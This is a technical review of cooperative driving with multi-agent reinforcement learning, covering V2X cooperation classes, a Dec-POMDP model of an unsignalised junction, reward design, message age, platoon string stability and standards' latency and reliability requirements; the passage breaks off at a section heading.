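# Cooperative driving with multi-agent reinforcement learning: latency, reliability and communication requirements

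## Vehicles that coordinate by radio and learn to drive together

In cooperative driving, road vehicles coordinate by exchanging radio messages. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges these messages with other CAVs or with a roadside unit (RSU), a fixed radio station by the road that can also sense traffic. These links are called vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), which includes direct links between vehicles, called vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V). Engineers have traditionally written the coordination rules by hand. A growing body of research instead uses multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) to train a policy, a function that turns what a vehicle knows into an action. In MARL, several decision-makers act in a shared environment, usually a simulator, and improve through trial, error and reward.

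Two CAVs might approach a junction without traffic lights on crossing roads. If each is driving at 50 km/h and is 55 metres from its stop line, both will arrive in four seconds. A lorry at the corner could block their cameras, radar and lidar so that neither detects the other until it is 15 metres from the line. A car that reacts within a fifth of a second and brakes about as hard as a dry road allows needs almost exactly that distance to stop. If a radio message alerts one car to the other at 55 metres, it can stop with gentle braking, which takes about 32 metres. It may not need to stop at all, because slowing to an average of 33 km/h would bring it to the line two seconds after the other car.

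### What a message adds to the sensors

*Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) recreates a crash reported by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which a driver ran a red light and struck the side of a Waymo car. A vehicle in the adjacent lane had blocked the Waymo car's sensors from detecting the driver's vehicle. In the recreation, built in the driving simulator CARLA, roadside data gave the automated car a view of the whole scene. The simulated car stood at its stop line throughout, so the experiment shows what the car could detect but not whether it would have braked in time.

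In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) replayed crashes from a German accident database in simulation. They compared automatic emergency braking that relies on the car's own sensors with a two-stage system, in which a V2X message triggers only partial braking and full braking still depends on the sensors. They found that the two-stage system had a high added benefit over sensors alone. This design is sensible because a wrong message would cause passengers some discomfort rather than an emergency stop.

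More information can also make a car too careful. *VAST* (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware at a junction with poor visibility, where another vehicle ignored the signal. V2X data increased the time to collision (p = 0.0071) and the gap between one vehicle leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it (p = 0.0001). But in two runs the car with V2X data ran out of time before reaching its goal, and the gap figures omit three runs in which it never crossed.

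A truck that blocks another vehicle's view can also share what its own sensors detect. *TruckV2X* (2025), a dataset of shared perception around trucks, includes a T-junction where a truck hides much of the scene from a CAV. When the CAV enters the junction, the truck's sensors can supply much of the hidden scene. The roadside unit becomes more useful later, once the truck no longer blocks its view as well.

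A sensor with a clear line of sight can measure another vehicle's position and speed, but not its intention. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a preparatory study from the European telecommunications standards body, points out that road users who cannot predict each other drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps. Better perception reduces that uncertainty, but only the other vehicle can resolve it, by transmitting its plan. The plan is still only as good as that vehicle's knowledge of its own position, and an error of a couple of metres can place the planned manoeuvre in the wrong lane.

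### Four tasks and four classes of cooperation

Most research on cooperative driving concerns one of four tasks. In platooning, a line of CAVs travels with short gaps, and messages let a follower learn of braking several vehicles ahead that its own sensors can't see. A well-designed platoon has string stability, meaning that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. In on-ramp merging, a vehicle has to find a gap on the main road, or get other vehicles to open one, before its own lane ends. A cooperative lane change is similar, except that the vehicle can usually postpone it if its neighbours do not make room. At junctions without traffic lights, vehicles whose paths cross have to settle the order in which they go.

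*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the latest revision of standard J3216 from the engineering body SAE International, provides the common vocabulary for the messages. It has four classes of cooperation, A to D. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary whose definitions follow the 2021 edition, puts them in order of increasing cooperation.

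In Class A, status-sharing, a vehicle broadcasts its own state and what it perceives around it (FAME, *Status-sharing cooperation*, 2025). At the junction behind the lorry, a position and a speed would be enough to reveal the hidden car. In Class B, intent-sharing, the sender also broadcasts what it plans to do, for instance to go straight on without stopping. Receivers don't have to act on the plan, and under the definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) every vehicle must still drive competently whatever the others do.

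In Class C, or agreement-seeking, cooperation, one car proposes an action to another, such as waiting, and the other accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal. According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), this differs from Class B in that a vehicle may propose plans for others. ETSI places lane changes, merges and junction crossings in this class. It also allows a car to accept a proposal indirectly, by changing the predicted path in its routine status broadcasts.

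In Class D, prescriptive cooperation, one party directs and the other complies. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), this requires a prior understanding that the receiver will obey under particular circumstances. ETSI compares it to a red light and would reserve it for senders with special permission, such as the police or emergency services. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge of this kind, in which roadside infrastructure directs the vehicles.

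SAE expressly says that its cooperation classes do not imply that safe automated driving requires radio. The classes place different demands on the radio link. The next status broadcast soon replaces a lost one, but an agreement needs at least a proposal and a reply. If each of those two messages has an independent 95% chance of arriving in time, the chance that both do is about 90%.

### A junction written as a Dec-POMDP

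To train a policy, researchers usually model the driving task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Decentralised" means that each vehicle picks its own action, and "partially observable" means that each knows only part of the situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken now.

Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, provide a good worked case because their task is close to the opening example. Their simulated junction has four approaches with three lanes each. Half the vehicles are CAVs, and the other half are human-driven vehicles (HVs), which send no messages. An RSU observes the HVs and broadcasts their states. The Dec-POMDP is the tuple

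$$(I,\ S,\ O_i,\ A_i,\ P,\ R,\ \gamma)$$

and each symbol has a plain driving meaning.

| Symbol | Formal name | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | Agents | The CAVs. At any moment only those at the front of their lane and within 55 m of the stop line make a decision |
| $S$ | States | Every vehicle's position, speed, acceleration, distance to the stop line, waiting time, lane, intended movement and type (CAV or HV) |
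| $O_i$ | Observations of CAV $i$ | Its own current state, plus the latest valid record it has received about each other vehicle |
| $A_i$ | Actions of CAV $i$ | Stop (stay behind the line) or Go (proceed into the junction), revised every 0.1 s |
| $P$ | Transition function | How the traffic moves in the next 0.1 s given everyone's actions, including how the human drivers behave |
| $R$ | Reward | A score for progress, delay, collisions and queues |
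| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | How much a later reward counts. At the value of 0.99 used here, a reward ten seconds away is worth about 37% of an immediate one |

The aim is to find a joint policy $\pi$, with one decision rule per vehicle, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. Radio affects the third row because a lost message changes only what one vehicle knows about the traffic, not the traffic's true state.

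In strictly cooperative reinforcement learning, all agents share one reward, but driving studies often combine individual and shared rewards. Fan and colleagues give each CAV its own reward plus a common one for the whole junction. In *COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each vehicle maximises its own reward plus the average reward of all active vehicles. The shared part matters because a car rewarded only for its own progress has no reason to let a long queue go first.

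### How the training works

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to organise learning and driving. A central controller can do both, but it then needs every vehicle's state at every moment on the real road. Each vehicle can instead learn and act alone, but its environment then keeps changing as the others learn. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) combines the two approaches. The algorithm trains on pooled information from all the vehicles, which the simulator already has, and on the road each vehicle runs the finished policy on its own observations.

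Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is a widely used CTDE algorithm. It trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. After each batch of simulated driving, the algorithm compares the results with the critic's estimates. It makes Go more likely in similar situations if Go led to a better result than expected, and less likely if the result was worse.

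The "proximal" part limits how far one update can move the policy. Fan and colleagues use the common limit of 20%. If the policy chose Go with probability 0.50 and this turned out well, raising the probability above 0.60 in that update does not improve the training objective any further. Without such a limit, a few lucky crossings could make the policy reckless, and every other vehicle in training would suddenly have neighbours that drive differently.

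In the usual version of centralised training, the critic receives pooled information about all the vehicles. Fan and colleagues give the critic only the information received by the vehicle it is evaluating. In their method, "centralised" means that all CAVs pool their experience to train one shared actor and one shared critic. The critic is not used after training.

### The price of a collision

What the vehicles learn depends on the reward. A minimal one for the junction, with weights chosen here purely for illustration, is

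$$r_t = w_p\,\text{exit}_t - w_d\,\text{wait}_t - w_c\,\text{crash}_t$$

where $\text{exit}_t$ is 1 at the step when the car leaves the junction, $\text{wait}_t$ is 1 for each step it stands still, and $\text{crash}_t$ is 1 if it collides. Suppose the car can go now, with probability $p$ of a collision, or wait $n$ steps and then cross safely. Going now is worth $w_p(1-p) - w_c p$ on average, and waiting is worth $w_p - n w_d$. Leaving discounting aside, going now therefore scores better whenever

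$$p < \frac{n\,w_d}{w_p + w_c}.$$

Suppose a car earns 10 points for leaving the junction and loses 0.1 points for each tenth of a second it waits, so a five-second wait loses 5 points. With a collision penalty of 40, the best policy accepts any risk below 10% to save those five seconds. A penalty of 490 lowers the threshold to 1%, and 4,990 lowers it to 0.1%. In dense traffic with human drivers, the risk of entering rarely falls to zero, so a car trained with a very high penalty may sit at the line while the queue grows behind it. No finite penalty rules out collisions, because the best policy still accepts a small enough risk to save time.

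Fan and colleagues use a reward with eight terms. A car earns points for moving towards the line, for getting through (fewer the longer it has waited) and for yielding to a longer conflicting queue. It loses points for delay, for choosing Go when its path overlaps in time with another vehicle's, and for a collision. The reward also scores the whole junction, adding points for vehicles cleared and deducting points for vehicles queuing. Fan and colleagues give the sign and trigger of each term but no numerical weights, so a reader cannot work out how heavily the reward penalises a collision.

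### Learned and hand-written coordination

One reason to use learning is that many vehicles affect one another. With twelve lanes feeding the junction, the twelve leading vehicles could in principle pass in 479 million different orders, even ignoring speeds and the cars behind. Many orders are equivalent because some paths do not cross, and a good scheduler discards most of the rest. The greater difficulty is that each vehicle has to act on its own partial information. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP with a fixed horizon is NEXP-complete even for two agents, so no efficient general method exists. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) write in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that programming actions by hand in advance is nearly impossible in such settings. Reinforcement learning searches for a good solution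 by trial and error, without guaranteeing the best one. Training happens in simulators because this trial and error would be dangerous with real cars.

A large advantage of hand-written rules is that people can read them. One rule-based method that Fan and colleagues tested estimates each car's arrival time as its distance divided by its speed, and stops the lower-priority car if two arrival times are too close. If a car stops unexpectedly, an engineer can find the rule responsible. Model predictive control (MPC) is more flexible. At each step, the controller uses a model of vehicle motion to predict the next few seconds, computes the accelerations that minimise a cost function within explicit limits, such as a minimum gap, and applies only the first before repeating the process. If the model is accurate and a solution exists, the plan is guaranteed to respect the limits, and control theorists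 have standard ways to prove that a solution will keep existing. A neural network offers no such means of checking. The weakness of both rules and MPC is their assumptions. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue, simplified models of vehicle motion are hard to sustain in dense traffic, where every vehicle's movement affects the others, and people do not drive as such models assume.

Fan and colleagues compared learned and hand-written controllers over 45 simulated episodes with 90 vehicles each.

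| Controller | Type | Vehicles that crossed | Vehicles in a collision | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Hand-written | 92.30% | 1.17% | 58.18 s |
| Arrival-time rule | Hand-written | 100.00% | 0.20% | 97.47 s |
| Mixed-Traffic Controller | Learned, with a conflict-resolution step | 92.56% | 0.00% | 52.89 s |
| MLP-MAPPO | Learned | 74.64% | 3.89% | 31.13 s |
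| Attn-MAPPO | Learned | 73.04% | 6.68% | 30.00 s |
| SIGN-MAPPO | Learned, with a hand-written check on each Go | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.28 s |
| All-Go | Every CAV simply goes | 70.02% | 6.56% | 30.37 s |

The crossing times include only the vehicles that got through, which makes the three controllers that left a quarter or more of the traffic behind look better than they were. SIGN-MAPPO was about a minute per vehicle faster than the arrival-time rule. Its collision rate was also lower, at 0.10% against 0.20%, but that difference is much less meaningful because it amounts to about four vehicles against eight out of 4,050.

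Of the two plain MAPPO policies, Attn-MAPPO did about as badly as sending every CAV straight in, and MLP-MAPPO did only somewhat better, so learning alone was not enough to manage the junction. The two strongest learned controllers both include a step that resolves conflicts between vehicles. In SIGN-MAPPO, this step was still changing 20–25% of the policy's choices late in training. These results favour combining learning with hand-written rules, but they do not show how learning compares with MPC, because no MPC controller was tested.

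### Latency, reliability and age of information

Three quantities describe how well a radio link serves a driving policy. End-to-end latency is the time from a message leaving the sending application to its arrival at the receiving application. Reliability is the probability that a message of a given size arrives within a given time, so a late message counts as a failure, just as a lost one does. Age of information is the time since the newest received message was generated, which is how out of date the receiving car's information is when it acts.

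Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h sends its position every 100 milliseconds (ms), and each message takes 60 ms to arrive. The receiver's information is 60 ms old when a message arrives and 160 ms old just before the next one replaces it. If that next message is lost, the age reaches 260 ms even though latency is still 60 ms. By then the sender has moved about 3.6 metres from its reported position. The acceptable age depends on the manoeuvre and the gaps between vehicles.

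Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and find that most existing approaches assume instantaneous, reliable communication with unlimited bandwidth. However, Fan and colleagues are among those who model delay and loss, and others build the delay into the Dec-POMDP itself.

In Dec-POMDP terms, the assumption makes every received record equal to the true state. All CAVs then have the same information about one another, and if they apply the same priority rule, they arrive at the same order. With real links, their information can differ. If one of the two cars behind the lorry speeds up and the message reporting this is lost, the other car still has the old speed, calculates that it will arrive first, and goes. The car that sped up has current information about both, calculates that it will arrive first itself,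 and goes too. On an open road, either car's sensors would reveal the mistake at once, but here the lorry blocks the view until 15 metres from the line.

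## How late and how unreliable messages may be

Whether a lost message matters depends on how far a vehicle can travel, and how much it can change its speed, before the next one gets through. Suppose a car broadcasts its status every $T$ seconds and each message takes $L$ seconds to arrive. The age of the receiver's data normally peaks at $L + T$, and after $k$ losses in a row the peak is

$$A_k = L + (k+1)\,T$$

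With ten messages a second and 20 ms latency, the age of the newest message received usually peaks at 120 ms, and three losses in a row raise the peak to 420 ms. Halving the latency would cut that by 10 ms, whereas sending twice as often would cut it by 200 ms if the radio still lost three messages in a row. A gap of a given length affects the receiver in the same way whatever caused it. *Optimal Scheduling for Discounted Age Penalty Minimization in Multi-Loop Networked Control* (2019) notes that, in control over networks generally, age rises with high delay, packet loss and a low update rate.

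Losing three messages in a row is more common than it sounds. If each message independently has a 10% chance of failing, the probability that one message arrives and at least the next three are lost is $0.9 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0009$. At ten messages a second, such a run starts about every 111 seconds on one link, and about every 5.6 seconds for a car listening to 20 others. Cutting the loss rate to 1% lengthens these intervals to about 28 hours for one link and 84 minutes for 20. Real radio links have these runs more often at the same average loss rate, because whatever blocked one message, such as a passing lorry, is often still there for the next.

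### What old data cost

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 12.6 metres in 420 ms. Its last message also contains its speed, so a sensible receiver estimates the car's current position by assuming that the speed has stayed constant. The worst case is a sender that starts to brake hard just after its last successful message. If it brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, after 420 ms it is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.42^2 \approx 0.7$ metres behind the predicted position, but it is travelling 3.4 m/s slower than reported.

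By the same formula, if a vehicle can tolerate a position error $e$ and its neighbour can brake at $a$, the data may be at most $\sqrt{2e/a}$ old. For an error of half a metre and braking at 8 m/s², the limit is about 350 ms, which allows for two lost messages in a row in the example but not three. Without extrapolation, the position error for a car moving at 30 m/s would reach half a metre in 17 ms.

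The speed error is the more dangerous of the two, because the follower does not brake until it learns of the braking. If both cars eventually brake equally hard to a standstill, the gap shrinks by the follower's speed times its delay in reacting. At 30 m/s, a delay of 420 ms removes 12.6 metres from the gap, not counting the time the follower's own brakes need. The car directly behind would usually detect the braking by radar much sooner. A vehicle whose sensors cannot see the sender is exposed to the full loss unless it has kept an extra margin for old data.

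Delay matters less at a junction. Suppose a car is 55 metres from the line at 50 km/h when it sends a message, then accelerates at 2 m/s² for 420 ms and holds its new speed. If no newer message arrives in that time, another car's estimate of its arrival time will be wrong by about 0.2 seconds. This error is small compared with a two-second gap between crossing cars, but it can reverse the order of two cars that expect to arrive almost together. A policy that decides every 0.1 seconds, like the one Fan and colleagues trained, would make about four decisions using the same message.

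### Why delay forces platoons apart

In a platoon, old data can do harm even when no vehicle brakes hard. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses radar to hold a gap to the vehicle ahead. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses information received by radio, typically that vehicle's acceleration. Both usually keep a constant time headway $h$, so the gap is a fixed standstill distance plus $h$ times the speed. At 25 m/s, a headway of 0.5 seconds gives a gap of 12.5 metres plus the standstill distance.

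The effect of delay is clearest in a type of controller that Jeroen Ploeg, Sinan Öncü and colleagues analysed in the early 2010s. Each vehicle broadcasts the acceleration it has commanded, $U$, and the follower combines this with feedback on its own spacing error $E$:

$$(1+hs)\,U_i = K(s)\,E_i + e^{-\theta s}\,U_{i-1}$$

Here $i-1$ is the vehicle ahead, $\theta$ is the communication delay, $K$ is the feedback controller and $s$ is the Laplace variable, which stands for differentiation with respect to time. If $G(s)$ describes how a commanded acceleration becomes a change of position, the spacing error is $E_i = G\,U_{i-1} - (1+hs)\,G\,U_i$. Substituting this and writing $P = GK$ gives the transfer function between neighbouring vehicles:

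$$\Gamma(s) = \frac{U_i}{U_{i-1}} = \frac{1}{1+hs}\cdot\frac{e^{-\theta s}+P(s)}{1+P(s)}$$

Setting $s = j\omega$ gives $|\Gamma(j\omega)|$, the factor by which the amplitude of a disturbance of frequency $\omega$ changes from one vehicle to the next. The platoon is string stable if $|\Gamma(j\omega)| \le 1$ at every frequency.

Without delay, $e^{-\theta s}$ equals 1 and the second fraction cancels. This leaves $|\Gamma| = 1/\sqrt{1+h^2\omega^2}$, which is below 1 for any positive headway at any frequency above zero. The follower carries out a smoothed copy of the preceding vehicle's command, and the smoothing reduces the amplitude of any oscillation. Without delay, even a 0.1-second headway would therefore give string stability.

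With delay, the second fraction becomes $1 - (1-e^{-\theta s})/(1+P)$. For very slow waves $P$ is large, so the delay hardly matters, and the factor $1/(1+hs)$ damps fast ones. In between, the second fraction exceeds 1, and only a longer headway can compensate. For vehicles that carry out commands at once, with feedback $K = k_p + k_d s$ and a short delay, the worst frequency is close to $\sqrt{k_p}$ and the condition becomes approximately

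$$h^2 \ge \frac{2\theta}{k_d} + \frac{k_p\,\theta^2}{k_d^2}$$

The first term dominates, so the minimum headway grows roughly as the square root of the delay. Moderate gains of $k_p = 0.2\ \text{s}^{-2}$ and $k_d = 0.7\ \text{s}^{-1}$ give the following values.

| Communication delay | Minimum headway | Moving part of the gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | any above zero | – |
| 10 ms | 0.17 s | 4 m |
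| 20 ms | 0.24 s | 6 m |
| 50 ms | 0.38 s | 9 m |
| 100 ms | 0.54 s | 13 m |
| 150 ms | 0.66 s | 17 m |

If this platoon drove at a headway of 0.3 seconds with a delay of 150 ms, a speed wave with a period of 14 seconds would grow by about 3.4% at each vehicle and nearly double over 20 vehicles. Stronger feedback (a higher $k_d$) shortens the minimum headway, but it also amplifies sensor noise and is limited by the slow response of real engines and brakes. A platoon that holds a fixed distance in metres has $h = 0$, so it cannot tolerate any delay under this controller.

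Infrequent messages act like extra delay. If a follower holds the last received command until the next one arrives, the age of its data is, on average, the latency plus half the interval between messages. Ten messages a second with 20 ms latency therefore act roughly like a 70 ms delay, which raises the minimum headway from 0.24 to about 0.45 seconds. At fifty messages a second, the minimum headway is about 0.29 seconds.

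Independent losses of 10% raise the average age of the data only from 70 to 81 ms, which adds about 0.03 seconds to the minimum headway. String stability therefore depends mostly on the average age of the data, while avoiding a crash in emergency braking depends on rare long gaps between messages, so a link can be good enough for one and not the other.

### Headways in published designs

Real vehicles need a longer headway than the ideal formula suggests, partly because they don't respond at once. *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2025) studies the delay between a command and the resulting acceleration, leaving out radio delay. If this actuation delay is unknown but at most $\tau_0$, the paper finds a minimum headway of $2\tau_0$ for ACC and $2\tau_0/(1+k_a)$ for CACC, where $k_a$, always below 1, is the weight on the acceleration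 of the vehicle ahead. With $\tau_0 = 0.5$ seconds and $k_a = 0.5$, ACC needs 1 second and CACC needs 0.67 seconds. The proof shows that suitable gains exist above these values, but it doesn't rule out a controller that works below them.

This is consistent with the result that any positive headway works without radio delay. In the earlier model, each follower receives the acceleration command of the vehicle ahead and has the same dynamics, so the two lags match. Ma and colleagues instead give the follower the measured acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which already trails the command by that vehicle's lag, and they require stability for every lag up to the limit. Broadcasting intended acceleration is therefore more useful than broadcasting measured acceleration, provided the vehicles respond alike.

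Listening to several vehicles ahead also helps. For $r$ predecessors, Ma and colleagues' bound becomes

$$h > \frac{4\tau_0}{(1+r)(1+r\,k_a)}, \qquad k_a < \frac{1}{r}$$

so two predecessors with $k_a = 0.4$ bring the minimum in their example down to 0.37 seconds. Radio delay takes some of this gain away. Abolfazli, Besselink and Charalambous (2023), in *Minimum Time Headway in Platooning Systems Under the MPF Topology*, and *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) both examine how the minimum headway depends on delay when a vehicle follows more than one predecessor.

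*An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulated a controller that was string stable at a headway of 0.5 seconds on a demanding American driving cycle. At 0.2 seconds, the disturbance measure grew along the line of cars. The same paper gives a range of 0.6 to 1.5 seconds for the minimum headways reported for stable CACC platoons. At 25 m/s, those headways mean gaps of 15 to 37.5 metres plus the standstill distance.

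String stability is also not enough to rule out a collision. It limits the size of a disturbance as it travels back through the platoon but does not constrain the sign of each gap, so every wave can shrink while one gap still briefly falls below its standstill distance. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that a controller must also be externally positive, meaning that a positive input never produces a negative output.

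Böhm and colleagues use one number, the delay measure $\Delta$, to describe how slowly a vehicle follows. If the vehicle ahead speeds up by 1 m/s and the follower eventually matches it, the gap grows by $\Delta$ metres in the meantime. An ACC vehicle settles at its intended gap only if its headway equals $\Delta$. To drive closer, a CACC vehicle follows a "virtual predecessor", a weighted mix of vehicles further ahead.

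Suppose that $\Delta$ is 0.8 seconds and the desired headway is 0.5 seconds, so the nearest two vehicles ahead are 0.5 and 1.0 seconds away. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 put the virtual predecessor 0.8 seconds ahead. Communication delay adds to $\Delta$, so a delay of 0.15 seconds moves the target to 0.95 seconds and changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, without changing the headway. A delay of 0.25 seconds moves the target to 1.05 seconds, which is beyond the second vehicle, so the platoon must either use data from a third vehicle or increase its headway to 0.525 seconds.

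Böhm and colleagues keep the set of vehicles fixed and adjust the headway as network quality changes, because a fixed headway long enough to be safe under all network conditions would waste road space most of the time. They tested the method in simulation and on small-scale vehicles. It still needs a monitor that can distinguish lasting deterioration from brief jitter, which they leave to future work. Until the monitor detects a deterioration, the platoon keeps driving at a headway chosen for a better network.

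### What the standards require

ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026) contains the best-known figures. It is the European edition of TS 22.186, a specification from 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks. The specification dates from 2017, and the July 2026 version (Release 19) only corrects references and terminology. The table lists its main requirements for the three groups of applications closest to cooperative driving, with a data rate where the specification gives no payload.

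| Application | Payload or data rate | Messages per second | Maximum latency | Reliability | Minimum range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Platooning** | | | | | |
| Lowest automation | 300–400 bytes | 30 | 25 ms | 90% | – |
| Low automation | 6,500 bytes | 50 | 20 ms | – | 350 m |
| High automation | 65 Mbit/s | – | 20 ms | – | 180 m |
| Highest automation | 50–1,200 bytes | 30 | 10 ms | 99.99% | 80 m |
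| Reports to vehicles and RSUs | 50–1,200 bytes | 2 | 500 ms | – | – |
| **Advanced driving** | | | | | |
| Cooperative collision avoidance | 2,000 bytes | 100 | 10 ms | 99.99% | – |
| Information sharing, lower automation | 6,500 bytes | 10 | 100 ms | – | 700 m |
| Information sharing, higher automation | 53 Mbit/s | – | 100 ms | – | 360 m |
| Emergency trajectory alignment | 2,000 bytes | – | 3 ms | 99.999% | 500 m |
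| Junction safety data, vehicle to RSU | 450 bytes | 50 | – | – | – |
| Lane change, lower automation | 300–400 bytes | – | 25 ms | 90% | – |
| Lane change, higher automation | 12,000 bytes | – | 10 ms | 99.99% | – |
| **Extended sensors** | | | | | |
| Sensor data, lower automation | 1,600 bytes | 10 | 100 ms | 99% | 1,000 m |
| Sensor data, higher automation | 25 Mbit/s | – | 10 ms | 95% | – |
| Sensor data, higher automation | 50 Mbit/s | – | 3 ms | 99.999% | 200 m |
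| Sensor data, higher automation | 25 Mbit/s | – | 10 ms | 99.99% | 500 m |
| Sensor data, higher automation | 10 Mbit/s | – | 50 ms | 99% | 1,000 m |
| Sensor data, imminent collision | 1,000 Mbit/s | – | 10 ms | 99.99% | 50 m |
| Video, lower automation | 10 Mbit/s | – | 50 ms | 90% | 100 m |
| Video, higher automation | 700 Mbit/s | – | 10 ms | 99.99% | 200 m |
| Video, higher automation | 90 Mbit/s | – | 10 ms | 99.99% | 400 m |

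The range column for platooning and advanced driving assumes vehicles travelling at 130 km/h. Where the reliability column is blank, reliability should still be "sufficient", according to a note to the platooning and advanced-driving tables. For platooning, the specification also calls for relative positions along the road accurate to within half a metre. Hard braking produces an error of that size in about 350 ms.

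The strictest latency limits are difficult to explain by vehicle motion alone. At 130 km/h, shortening a delay from 10 ms to 3 ms reduces the distance travelled during the delay by 25 centimetres, and brakes take far longer than 10 ms to build up force. A 3 ms limit makes more sense if vehicles have to exchange several messages to agree on an evasive manoeuvre. Six messages in sequence would take 18 ms at 3 ms each and 60 ms at 10 ms each.

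5GAA, an association of car makers and telecommunications companies, covers similar applications over cellular V2X in *C-V2X Use Cases and Service Level Requirements Volume II* (2025) and briefly explains its figures.

| Application | Payload or data rate | Messages per second | Maximum latency | Reliability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, neighbouring vehicles | 100 bytes | 20 | 50 ms | 99.9% | 15 m |
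| Platoon, leader and members | 300 bytes | 20 | 50 ms | 99.9% | 195 m |
| Opening a gap, among the cooperating vehicles | 2 Mbit/s | – | 50 ms | 99.9% | 1,310–2,200 m |
| Opening a gap, to the vehicle that asked | 2 Mbit/s | – | 100 ms | 99.9% | 1,310–2,200 m |
| Hazard warning | 300 bytes | on event | 20 ms | 99.9% | 300 m |

For platooning, 5GAA allows two to five times the latency that 3GPP does, partly because of the vehicles it assumes. 5GAA assumes six 20-metre trucks with 15-metre gaps between them, 195 metres in total, travelling at about 82 km/h. At that speed, a truck travels 1.1 metres in 50 ms.

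5GAA derives its ranges from vehicle motion, but not its latencies. To open a 100-metre gap on a city road, it assumes that vehicles take 5 seconds to synchronise and then drive 2 m/s slower for 50 seconds. At 22 m/s, they cover 1,210 metres in that time, and adding the gap gives 1,310. For the platoon, it judges that short gaps need a latency of 50 ms and that 99.9% reliability should be enough. The latency figure can matter little. The hazard warning's 300-metre range gives a car at 250 km/h about four seconds to respond, and the car travels only 1.4 metres during the 20 ms latency. Sending the warning three times, 100 ms apart, over a link with independent 10% losses would also reach 99.9% reliability, and the car would travel only about 15 metres before the last copy arrived.

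### Two figures do not fix the age

The platooning rows for 3GPP's lowest level of automation and for neighbouring vehicles in 5GAA's platoon are nearly equivalent when measured by how often the data are about 150 ms old. The 3GPP row specifies 25 ms and 90% reliability at 30 messages a second, and the 5GAA row specifies 50 ms and 99.9% at 20 messages a second. If failures are independent and messages arrive just within the limit, data on the 3GPP link reach an age of 158 ms after three losses in a row, which happens about every 37 seconds. Data on the 5GAA link reach 150 ms after a single loss, which happens about every 50 seconds.

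Calculating how old the data may be therefore requires at least a message rate and some description of how losses cluster, as well as latency and reliability figures. The 3GPP rows for lane changes and emergency trajectory alignment have no message rate. 5GAA lists 20 messages a second between a platoon leader and its members, but describes the leader's messages as triggered by events, so a gap in messages could mean either that nothing has changed or that a message was lost.

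ETSI sets the latency limits in the 3GPP rows end to end but defines reliability across the radio interface alone. A link could therefore meet its 99.99% reliability requirement while congested software in the receiving car delivered messages to the driving policy too late.

### From the link to the loop

Age of information is measured in one direction, but an action often depends on messages in both. Suppose an RSU directs traffic at a junction. Each car reports its state every 100 ms, and the report takes 20 ms to arrive, so the RSU may be working with data up to 120 ms old. It computes new instructions every 100 ms, and each takes another 20 ms to reach the car, which follows it until the next one arrives. Just before the next instruction arrives, the car is acting on a state measured up to 240 ms earlier, even though both radio links have met a 20 ms limit. Losing one message in each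 direction raises this to 440 ms.

de Sant Ana, Marchenko and colleagues (2021), in *Age of Loop for Wireless Networked Control Systems Optimization*, propose a measure for this. Age of loop is the time since the creation of the information behind the latest action or state. In one version, the clock starts when a sensor takes the reading that led to the current command. In the other, it starts when the controller issues the command whose effect appears in the latest reading. Either version counts both radio links and any waiting between them.

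De Sant Ana and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, which a remote controller kept upright by radio. The control cost, which combined the system's deviation from its target with the effort of correcting it, was lowest when the age of loop was close to zero. It hardly changed between 10 and 40 ms, but rose progressively beyond about 40 ms. A radio link designed for 10 ms instead of 40 would have used more bandwidth for almost no benefit. The team then used reinforcement learning to allocate bandwidth according to the age of loop and the channel quality, which significantly outperformed allocation based on fixed latency requirements.

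The 40 ms threshold applies to that pendulum, not to cars, but engineers can use the same method for driving. They can measure how driving performance changes with the age of the loop, find where it starts to deteriorate and decide which part of the loop to shorten. At the junction in the example, halving the latency of both links would reduce the age of the oldest data by 20 ms. Having the RSU compute instructions every 50 ms would reduce it by 50 ms, and having the cars report every 50 ms would reduce it by another 50 ms.

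## What vehicle radio links deliver

A radio signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, and a routine status message of about 300 bytes occupies the channel for a millisecond or less. Almost all the delay between one vehicle's measurement and another vehicle's action is spent waiting for the next sensor reading, a turn on the channel and the receiver's next decision.

### The latency budget of one message

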